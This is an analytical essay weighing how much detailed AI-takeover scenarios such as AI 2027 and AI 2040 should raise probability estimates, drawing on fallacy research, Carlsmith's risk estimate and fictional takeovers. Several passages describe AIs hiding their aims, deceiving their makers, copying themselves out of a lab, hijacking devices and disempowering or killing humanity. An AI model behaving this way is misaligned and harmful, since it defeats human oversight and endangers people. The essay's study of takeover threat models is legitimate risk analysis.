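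In Luuk's simulations, a superintelligence, modelled as a researcher who always chose the best available idea, needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field and 9.4 in a digital one. This gap follows largely from his assumptions that physical tests take 100 times as long and that intelligence cannot shorten them. A real superintelligence might run thousands of tests at once, or design one experiment to answer several questions. The model is more informative about approval procedures. When some steps in the digital field required slow authorisation, the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary researcher fell from 8.6 times to 2.8, because it wasted so little time elsewhere that waiting for permission took up most of its schedule. Luuk accepts that purely digital work can go much faster, and AI research is mostly digital, although computing power limits it too.

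Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, also distinguishes very capable AI from AI that can rapidly remake the physical world. *My AI Opinions* considers how long it might take to get from AGI to an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own labs and factories. He sees reason to expect a gap, since training data make it easier to improve up to the human level than beyond it, and the first AIs to beat experts may be brilliant in some respects and foolish in others.

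Epoch AI finds it plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce AIs far beyond human experts, but says that hardly anyone on either side of the dispute has worked out how long such AIs would need to build particular technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology or a new kind of biological weapon. It recommends choosing one technology, stating what the AIs can do, and estimating the time and resources required. People have made such estimates successfully before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its successful examples with hindsight. Until more people do this work, confident claims about 2030 in either direction have little evidence to support them.

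The physical argument is a better reason to expect a later date than to rule out the outcome. If Consensus-1's factories doubled every year, people might get in its way in 2037 instead of 2030, after it had had seven more years to gain control. Kaveh's "by 2030" is therefore much easier to defend than "probably ever". His point that killing everyone would be difficult is stronger, and Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* also emphasises it. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. In AI 2027 drones hunt down the survivors, so the AI needs its machine industry for that too. Christiano's shorter route to a takeover avoids some of these problems, but an AI that seized power might still be unable to survive without people.

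### What everyone else is doing

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI "godlike" powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He leaves aside whether AI will advance as quickly as the scenario assumes. In AI 2027, cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029, even in the bad ending. A world with such medicine should also be much better at stopping an epidemic. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in people's buildings. He makes the same argument about computer security, where AI could find flaws in software before its release, and about persuasion, where people could have their own AIs check what they are told. He calls his arguments speculative, and they don't establish how well each defence would work.

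The defences don't have to be perfect. Suppose an AI already controls 90% of the world's resources. A successful attack would bring it the remaining 10%, but after a failed one it might lose everything. If resources are all it cares about, it should attack only if it is more than 90% sure of winning. Buterin thinks that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI in such a position. Deterrence works less well if the AI expects people to shut it down or build a rival, because then waiting is dangerous too.

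Buterin names three conditions for the defences to work. Consensus-1 must not control whoever runs local security, it must not be able to hack all the defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. AI 2027 breaks the first condition. By 2030 the Chinese AI that might have protected people from the American one has already made a secret deal with it. The cures presumably come from these same AIs, which have no reason to supply defences against themselves. The lack of defence therefore follows from the scenario's assumption that no powerful AI is left on humanity's side, and the deal between the AIs matters more to the ending than the details of the disease.

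If other AIs do remain loyal to people, the result depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it, and a lead of months can be large during a takeoff. With a progress multiplier of 50, as in September 2027, OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent is worth up to 100 months (just over eight years) of ordinary progress in algorithms.

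The gap would stay that large only if there were plenty left to discover. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that faster research also reaches its limits sooner. If ordinary science would have exhausted the possible improvements in five to ten years, a multiplier of 100 would exhaust them in about 18 to 37 days. A rival two months behind could then catch up before the leader had built many factories, unless the leader sabotaged it first. So Buterin's case is strongest if AI improves very rapidly and then levels off, or if it improves slowly throughout. Kokotajlo and colleagues have the better case if rapid improvement continues for a long time.

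This disagreement affects what people should do now. Someone who thinks defence is hopeless has a reason to help the most careful company win the race. Buterin thinks this could make everyone less safe, because nobody could resist the winner if its AI turned out to have the wrong aims. He would rather slow the most advanced AI, preferably through a treaty on hardware, and spread defensive technology widely enough that no single AI can overpower everyone else.

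## The case that a detailed story is a poor guide to probability

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely, because one more thing has to come true. Details also make the story more convincing, because causes, motives and dates make it easier to picture than a bare claim, and people often mistake that ease for likelihood. Someone can raise this objection to AI 2027 whether they expect superintelligence next year or never, because it concerns only how much a good story should raise a reader's confidence.

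### The conjunction fallacy

The chance that two events both happen can't be greater than the chance that one of them does. Judging the pair to be more likely than one event alone is called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in many experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In the most famous one, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the first option was reworded to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller more likely.

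Professional forecasters showed the same pattern. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them analysts and many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high, even though adding an event cannot raise the probability. Participants also gave a higher probability to a 30% fall in American oil consumption combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%) than to the fall alone (0.22%).

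The added event raises people's estimates by supplying a cause. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from this conditional probability and don't lower it enough to account for the chance that no invasion happens. Another of their experiments supports this. In it, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the age belonged to an unrelated man and so couldn't help explain the heart attack.

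The Istanbul result can be read more charitably, since each forecaster saw only one version and so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the people who read about Poland learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked, in which case the lower estimate was the worse one. A scenario can help readers in this way. But a reader who learns of a new route should also raise their estimate of the outcome by any route, by at least as much. Someone who finishes AI 2027 may reasonably think an AI takeover likelier than before. But they should never think that a takeover after China steals a model, a memo leaks and a committee votes 6–4 is likelier than a takeover by any route.

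The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, with some sympathy for both sides. If Gigerenzer is right, a simple remedy is to imagine 100 possible futures, count those in which AI takes over by 2030, and then count how many of those also include the theft of a model. The second number can't be larger than the first.

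Tversky and Kahneman thought a scenario could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using one as the main way to estimate a probability. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they pointed out that relying on a story biases estimates towards outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds. A plan can also fail in many ways, each unlikely, and a single story cannot include them all. AI 2027, for example, leaves out market crashes and wars.

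### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. At 80% per step, it is about 11%. A reader could therefore find every step believable and still be right to think the whole story unlikely.

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complains that AI 2027 never does this calculation. It estimates no probabilities for the crucial steps and describes no serious alternatives, so he thinks it relies on vivid writing where it should rely on forecasting. He then does the calculation himself for the ending in which AI has replaced humanity with tame, human-like creatures by 2035. He assumes that this ending requires eight independent conditions, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and gets a probability of about one in 26 billion.

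That number depends entirely on his inputs. With eight steps at 50% the result would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. The steps are also not independent, since AI that was great at AI research would make the later technical breakthroughs more likely. Marcus himself says that if such AI arrives late, the rest of the story moves back, which would delay the takeoff rather than prevent it. His complaint about missing probabilities is more justified for the plot than for the milestones. He acknowledges that an appendix gives three forecasts for the date of superhuman coding, only one of which gave at least a 50% chance of it by 2027.

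The general objection to calculations like this is that they commit the "multiple-stage fallacy". In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Yudkowsky criticised this the following spring, when Trump had passed four of the six. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

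Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. First, people fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had happened. A Trump who had already won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. Second, people avoid giving any stage a probability so high that it sounds overconfident, so they can make any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Third, they forget that other paths may lead to the same outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that these calculations may be especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy.

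Dependence between steps can greatly change the probability of the whole story. Suppose, in the ten-step example, that there is a 70% chance that AI research is easy to automate, in which case each step is 95% likely, and a 30% chance that it is hard, in which case each is 45% likely. Before any step has happened, each still has an 80% chance (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45). But the chance of all ten is now 42%, compared with 11% if the steps were independent. Once the first five have happened, there is a 99% chance that AI research is easy to automate, and the sixth step is 94% likely.

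Other routes to the same outcome also make it more likely. Three independent ten-step routes, each with an 11% chance, would give a 29% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice the routes share steps. Most stories of an AI takeover, for example, need someone to build a very capable AI first. If the three routes share their first five steps, the chance falls to 23%, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 33%, the chance of getting through the shared steps.

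*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to an outcome can also mislead. If someone names ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster and gives each only 10%, the chance of at least one is 65%. A worried person can therefore raise the estimate by adding routes, much as a sceptic can lower it by adding steps.

The probability of a sequence is still the product of the probabilities of its steps, as long as each one takes the earlier steps as given. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics would work was one of those Yudkowsky criticized, replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the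 Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

### Carlsmith and Soares

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It does not assume a fast takeoff. Joseph Carlsmith asks whether, by 2070, AI systems will permanently take power from humanity because their makers failed to give them the right aims, and multiplies six probabilities. Nate Soares gave his own numbers for the same six steps in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

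| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as strategy or research | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
| Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
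| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 95% |
| This ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares suspects that the 5% comes mostly from the method. If a careful person gives each of *n* steps a probability around one half, the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. The 5% lies between the products for six steps (about 1.5%) and three steps (12.5%). He also shows that the same method can produce the opposite conclusion. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), the chance of survival is only 22.5%, even though each of those probabilities is moderate.

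Carlsmith anticipated part of this in his report. He warns that readers may fail to update on earlier steps, that adding steps tends to lower the final probability, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some steps are false. He also warns that using very few steps can hide how much an argument assumes. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that some claims really are conjunctions, and that their probabilities should be multiplied. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. For less obvious cases, he recommends looking for a factor that would make several steps true together, such as a very fast takeoff, and giving it its own probability. But he doubts that one factor links all the steps here, because the difficulty of making AI safe has little to do with when powerful AI arrives.

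Most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares is about AI rather than arithmetic. Both also tried a three-step version. Carlsmith's result stayed at about 5%, and Soares's rose only from 69% to 77%. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith deliberately kept his versions consistent, but the change is much smaller than the gap between their estimates. They differ most on the third and fifth steps of the longer version, which cover how hard it is to build AI that will not seek power and whether people could recover from a first disaster. Using Soares's numbers for just those two steps raises Carlsmith's result from 5% to 27%.

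The calculation is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing a reliable number. Carlsmith says that low and high guesses for the steps give totals from about 1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10%.

### False precision

Marcus wanted more probabilities, but a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal thought AI 2027 had too many numbers with too little support. In a long critique in June 2025, titotal examined the code that forecast when superhuman coding would arrive. The forecast relied on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete.

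The forecasters gave about 40% weight to ordinary exponential growth in the horizon and about 40% to the "superexponential" curve that Lifland defended on AXRP, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the doublings together, including the first, take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = *T*/0.1 = 10*T*

With the model's central value of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The formula contains no starting horizon, so that date is the same whether today's AI can handle tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

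The superexponential curve has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose superhuman coding requires a horizon of about 250 hours, or six weeks' work, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. On that curve, the ten doublings take 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, would require nearly 46 doublings but take only about 45 months, a year and a quarter longer. With ordinary exponential growth, the same change would move the date from about 4 years away to 17. When a Reddit user ran the team's code with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for superhuman coding was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved out to 2035, presumably because many of the simulated runs used other curves.

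METR had only 11 data points at the time, too few to show which curve was right. titotal fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted well. One made the horizon infinite by 2030, while the other put it at a few months. The model's published range of dates did not fully reflect this uncertainty. For example, it allowed for different doubling times, but every superexponential run used the same 10%.

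titotal also found that some of the supporting material had little connection to the forecast. Members of the team had shared a graph of AI's rising time horizon as AI 2027's prediction and added new models to it as they came out, but the forecasting code had not produced that curve. Lifland compared it with actual runs of the model and agreed that it wasn't representative. In the version of the model that the team preferred, the write-up fitted a curve to scores on a test of research engineering, while the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word on finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought the write-up misleading.

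The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but disagreed with most of the critique. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the errors do not make the model bad. Kokotajlo and Lifland had earlier replied that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility, and challenged others to make a better forecast. They at first expected the corrections to barely change their median date, but Lifland later thought a significant change plausible.

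Lifland's next version let the 10% vary and put superhuman coding about two years later. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model made the date later again, in large part because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 then suggested an earlier date, because the speedup was larger than the team's models had predicted was likely. So finding that an assumption about the curve is wrong doesn't tell us whether the real date is earlier or later.

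titotal doesn't object to rough models as an exercise, but thinks people should not base life decisions on them and should prefer plans that work under many futures. *The practical value of flawed models*, whose author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to nearly zero when trying the code, accepts much of the critique but still defends the use of such models. Anyone choosing a career or a research budget has to act on some expectation, and a written model at least lets other people find the assumption that matters most. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the exchange for this reason in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. titotal could find the problem with the curve only because the team had published its code.

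### Writing several futures

Scenario planners usually avoid picking one story. The oil company Shell made this approach famous in the early 1970s, when its planners wrote several accounts of the oil market, including one in which exporting countries restricted supply and prices soared. Managers then had to consider how the company would cope in each. This preparation proved valuable during the 1973 embargo, and the planners had not needed to predict the date to provide it.

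A common version of the method starts with two important questions that nobody can answer yet. For AI, these might be whether automated research will greatly speed up progress and whether the US and China will cooperate. Planners combine the possible answers into four futures, write a story for each, and test a proposed policy against all four. Better security at AI companies looks useful in at least three of them, while a crash programme to build superintelligence first makes sense, if at all, only where progress is fast and the two countries are rivals.

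AI 2027's two endings differ over whether people keep control, but in both of them AI automates research in 2027, and the dates when superintelligence arrives are at most four months apart. A reader who doubts that speed has no alternative to compare. The Centre for Future Generations comes closer to the planners' method, because its set of scenarios includes one in which progress plateaus.

Contrasting stories can also mislead, because four futures presented side by side can look equally likely. A government with a limited budget can't prepare equally for all of them, so it still needs probabilities. The safest source is forecasts of single, checkable events, such as the automation of coding by a given year. The stories can then help people think through the consequences.

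A scenario written as a recommendation raises a further difficulty, since its writers choose events partly because they want them to happen. When AI 2040 came out in July 2026, a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project published a critique at the group's request. The consultant called the scenario an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. Readers can't easily tell which events the team wants, which it is neutral about, and which it dislikes but included for realism.

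The main example is the handover of control to AI. In the scenario, making AI safe becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. The consultant would want this to happen much more slowly, since most people could not understand and agree to it in that time. The team might agree but believe that nothing slower is politically possible, or it might consider 2040 a good date, and the story would look the same either way. The consultant had advised removing every date after the US–China agreement, because the pace from then on should depend on how the safety research goes and what voters want. With "2040" in the title, many people will think the team recommends giving AI control by that year.

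Judgments about what is realistic can also influence events. The consultant thinks AI 2040 treats a race between the US and China as the default and gives too little attention to conflicts inside each country, which could make both governments cautious about AI. If influential writers keep describing a race as inevitable, leaders may find it harder to avoid one.

Scott Alexander has said that the scenario idealises only America's decisions, which helps readers somewhat because it suggests that American decisions are recommendations and Chinese ones are predictions. But the handover is a joint decision, and even the American choices had to seem achievable. One commenter noted that the supplements discuss how desirable and plausible various policies are. Readers of the story alone still have to guess whether the team chose a particular event because it was good or because it was the best they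 thought they could get.

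## What fictional takeovers can show and what they leave out

Storytellers choose events to keep people watching or reading, so fiction is poor evidence about how a takeoff would go. Some stories still lay out their steps clearly enough for a reader to check. Four of these, spread over 55 years, make very different assumptions.

### Four takeovers

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a supercomputer full control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus sits inside a mountain with its own reactor to protect it from enemies, which also means nobody can turn it off. It detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link. The two machines begin with simple multiplication and soon reach mathematics that no person can follow. When the governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link in time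 for Colossus to stop the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town, and Colossus rules by threat from then on.

Nothing in the film explains the computers' sudden growth in ability. Linking two computers pools their knowledge and hardware, but that is far from enough to make them cleverer than every mathematician. But the plot hardly needs this growth, because a much less intelligent computer with the same missiles could make the same threats. The plot depends on the decision to give a machine weapons that nobody can take back. In AI 2040, people make a comparable handover only after years of research into making AI trustworthy.

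The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a quieter takeover, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secret group at a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI named Prometheus that is extraordinary at one task, programming AI systems. The Omegas start it at 9 a.m. on a Friday, and it finishes its first redesign by 10. By 2 p.m., version 5.0 is far ahead of anything they expected. That night it starts doing small online jobs for pay, and the team doubles its money every eight hours until it earns about a million dollars a day. The team moves on to animated series, then to technology companies with hidden owners, free news channels, and election campaigns for candidates Prometheus has picked. After about two years, the news channels shift from winning trust to changing opinions. Eventually an alliance of the Omegas' companies acts as a world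 government.

The account of the first day assumes that Prometheus can build a new version of itself in about an hour, whereas training a leading model in the 2020s takes weeks or months. Commercial success also comes extremely fast. Three months after launch, the media company earns over $100 million a day. An episode costs 49 cents, so if all the money came from single episodes, people would be buying about 200 million of them daily. The rest of the story depends on employees, journalists and rival companies all failing for years to discover who owns everything. Prometheus also obeys its makers throughout, but in *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book, Impett says Tegmark insists that it would escape their control sooner or later.

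The pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to help readers imagine a very fast takeoff that uses only already known kinds of neural network. In the story, a researcher reruns an experiment to add error bars that a reviewer asked for. The run is small enough to be exempt from a reporting rule, and by luck it produces a much better design. The new system reads an old web page about "Clippy", an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, and begins to suspect that it is Clippy because the page describes its own situation. It also works out that it could get enormous rewards by seizing the computers that calculate them. Overnight it breaks into a badly coded website and copies itself out. It steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power, and uses a flaw in the Linux operating system to occupy a billion devices. Within about a week it has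 trained a successor that equals or beats the best people at almost everything, and within a month it has wiped out humanity with nanomachines.

The lucky run is one of the sounder steps, though it looks like a cheat. If a breakthrough has a one in a million chance per run and researchers carry out a million runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The escape is harder but possible. The model in Gwern's story is 50 terabytes, and copying it in six hours takes a steady 18.5 gigabits per second, which a fast link between data centres can carry. The transfer doesn't set off the company's alarms because 50 terabytes no longer seems like much.

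The weakest step comes a few days later, when Clippy sets out to train a large successor on hijacked devices. The narrator admits that this would normally take so long that people would shut the network down first, so Clippy invents a method that cuts decades of training to days. Without that method, the story would be about an unusually destructive computer worm.

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) tells a story closer to AI 2027. It starts in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. An AI company uses AI to improve AI and produces a far more powerful successor, U3, which automates the company's research. People worry that they can't follow U3's thoughts, but competition between companies and countries keeps the project going. U3 behaves well while hiding aims of its own, becomes superintelligent, and secretly takes control of its makers' computer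 systems. A reader has to accept that self-improvement produces such a large jump and that U3 can deceive people who already have doubts about it.

### How drama distorts a takeover

A film needs a contest that people can follow, and *Colossus* has 100 minutes to show one. A single opponent is easier to follow than thousands of copies, so Colossus and Guardian merge and speak with one synthetic voice. The audience also has to understand the opponent's motives. Colossus explains itself in a worldwide broadcast, offering humanity "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". The broadcast also gives the film a visible turning point, after which everyone knows who is in charge. The hero has to matter too, so much of the resistance depends on Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus and pretends to have an affair with a colleague so that they can plot in private.

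A real loss of control might have none of these features, and a screenwriter would probably leave most of it out. A company could let AI approve purchases one year, recruit staff the next and set strategy the year after, without people losing control on any particular day. Thousands of copies of the AI might do the work in different offices. Many of the failures would be dull, such as an ignored alarm or a manager who lacks the authority to stop a system.

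Tegmark's and Gwern's stories keep more of what other fictional takeovers leave out. Tegmark's takeover is gradual, and most voters think their lives are improving while it happens. Gwern's story has a billion infected devices and no hero. The researcher who started the run that produced Clippy, the rogue AI, oversleeps, worries about a paper and argues on social media. At a national laboratory, a government AI called LevAIthan detects the attack and tells its overseers to push "the big red button". They don't have the authority, so they rerun the analysis, and Clippy destroys LevAIthan while they are checking.

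Both writers are less convincing about organisations that react well. In Gwern's story, the authorities eventually shut down large parts of the internet, but this mostly removes law-abiding companies and causes a recession. The Omegas' opponents include many rich and powerful people, who achieve almost nothing. In reality, some companies would probably disconnect in time, and some governments would probably investigate the mysterious new media empire. Buterin's complaint about the missing defences in AI 2027 applies even more strongly to these stories.

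Drama can also make AI look less dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be less fun to watch. So a regular filmgoer might overestimate both how malicious AI would be and how well people could fight back.

### Generalising from fictional evidence

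In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark and argues that correcting for such biases isn't enough, because a story has to follow one line of events and so can't express uncertainty. As a joke, he writes a scene whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%. A novelist has to choose one, and the AI 2027 team faced the same difficulty.

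Starting from a story also skips most of the work of forecasting. Yudkowsky measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking one future out of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits. After 98 bits only four are left, so nearly all the work goes into finding the few that deserve attention. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one future without any of the evidence that would justify considering it. The conjunction fallacy makes this worse, because a film's many details can make its future seem more likely, when each added detail can only lower the probability.

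A film can influence even people who know it is invented. *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies and ask who will win, when it might be more useful to ask what kinds of mind people could build. People also treat films as precedents. When they hear about a plan for very smart AI, they ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film's events had happened on another planet. Yudkowsky once treated a Vernor Vinge novel the same way, indignantly explaining that a character seemed weak only because he had lost most of his hardware.

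A story is evidence for a claim only if people are more likely to write it when the claim is true than when it is false. Hollywood would presumably have made *The Terminator* whether or not machines will ever rebel, so the film shouldn't raise or lower anyone's estimate of the chance that they will. Yet *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) complains that critics of the idea of superintelligence often attack film plots as if they were the scientific hypotheses. Showing that a robot uprising is silly doesn't refute Good's argument about machines designing better machines.

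Yudkowsky's argument allows fiction as illustration, and he later co-wrote the Sable story for that purpose. But it also suggests a risk that readers will remember the plot of such a story better than the argument it illustrates.

### What a story can establish

A story can refute the claim that something is impossible, provided that every step in the story is possible. The Omega story, for example, counters the claim that an AI without a body could never affect the physical world, because Prometheus stays in a sealed room while people carry out its plans. But fiction can also include impossible steps. Gwern rejects the idea of a virus-sized machine that can take apart any molecule, on grounds of physics and chemistry, and replaces it with a cooperating population of simpler nanomachines, but the story doesn't show that those would work either. A reader can therefore accept the escape as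 possible and suspend judgement on the ending, without assigning a probability to either.

Stories can also expose assumptions in real plans. The reporting rule in Gwern's story covers training runs above 50,000 petaflop-days (a measure of total computation), a threshold set with an earlier disaster in mind. It doesn't count the computing that went into the data and models a small run can now build on. The story isn't evidence that small runs are dangerous, but an official drafting a similar rule could check the draft for the same gap.

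The Omegas' security has another kind of gap, because they carry out Prometheus's business plans and political campaigns. They try to stop code from escaping by running some of Prometheus's software in a simulated computer that receives one audio file, produces one transcript and then has its memory wiped, and by refusing to sell computer games. But if Prometheus had aims of its own, it could pursue them through its advice without any code escaping.

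A third use of these stories is to make a mechanism clear. Colossus is built to stop wars and does so by taking away everyone's freedom, which makes it easy to see how a machine could fulfil its purpose disastrously. LevAIthan shows why making a system safer can slow it down. Its designers put people between its parts to check every message, which limits how fast it can work. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, the whole job can't go more than ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. However well we understand these mechanisms, we need evidence about a real system before believing that either will operate in it.

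Experiments can test some of the human parts of a story. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose simulating future technologies and measuring how people behave when the details vary. Researchers could put volunteers in the position of LevAIthan's overseers and record how many push the button, how many ask for a second analysis, and whether having clear authority changes what they do. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge serious doubts about whether such results carry over to the real future. Even a good simulation of the overseers would not show whether Clippy could exist.

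### Whether films and stories change beliefs

Many people get some of their ideas about AI from entertainment. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. It also cites a 2016 survey in which only 19% had seen none of several well-known AI films. Neither figure shows that the films changed anyone's mind.

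The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a survey experiment on autonomous weapons with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe for Good Authority. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots", and asked half the sample about science fiction films before asking about the weapons. Neither change had a significant effect overall. People who had seen many such films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. With about 500 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of around six percentage points, so the experiment may have missed a small effect. Answering a few questions about films is also a much weaker reminder of them than watching one.

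Watching a whole film can change how people see robots, though not necessarily by frightening them. The psychologist Markus Appel and co-authors showed participants either a full-length film with a humanlike robot in a main role or a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots are, which was associated with feeling more personally connected to them. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* found that among 287 people, those who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots, whether the films were positive or negative. This is only a correlation, and people who like robots may choose to watch films about them.

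Non-fiction can also shift opinions about AI risk, at least for a few hours. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median respondent put the risk that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment at 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book. The event also included a two-sided discussion, so the change can't be attributed to any one part of it, let alone to a story.

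Fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a good and a bad future with AI and, separately, to say what they thought would happen. Fifty mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of them had brought it up themselves. The students' good futures were mostly vague or domestic, with robots doing the dishes. Bad futures were easier for them to describe because they could draw on *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and some simply named the film. But most students thought the bad futures exaggerated and typically placed them 100 to 200 years away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic.

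The later group relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, although some found the films more believable now that chatbots could talk fluently. The students were studying non-technical subjects in one city, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. A 2026 literature review, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, also concludes that fiction's influence on the public is complex and depends heavily on context. Vicsek and Pinter noticed that a few students had reacted against the gloom and become more optimistic about AI, contrary to the usual fear of scaremongering. They suggest that people may dismiss a real concern just because it sounds like the plot of a film.

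## Why the public doubts, and why experts doubt

Few people mention science fiction when they explain their doubts about takeoff scenarios, so a resemblance to films is probably not their main reason. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities later asked Americans whether they agreed, and sorted the written explanations of the 31% who did not. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that only 2.9% of these explanations mentioned science fiction.

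### The reasons Americans gave in 2023

Some people gave more than one reason. The last column shows each share as a rough percentage of the whole sample, including those who agreed with the statement.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
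| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% | 2% |
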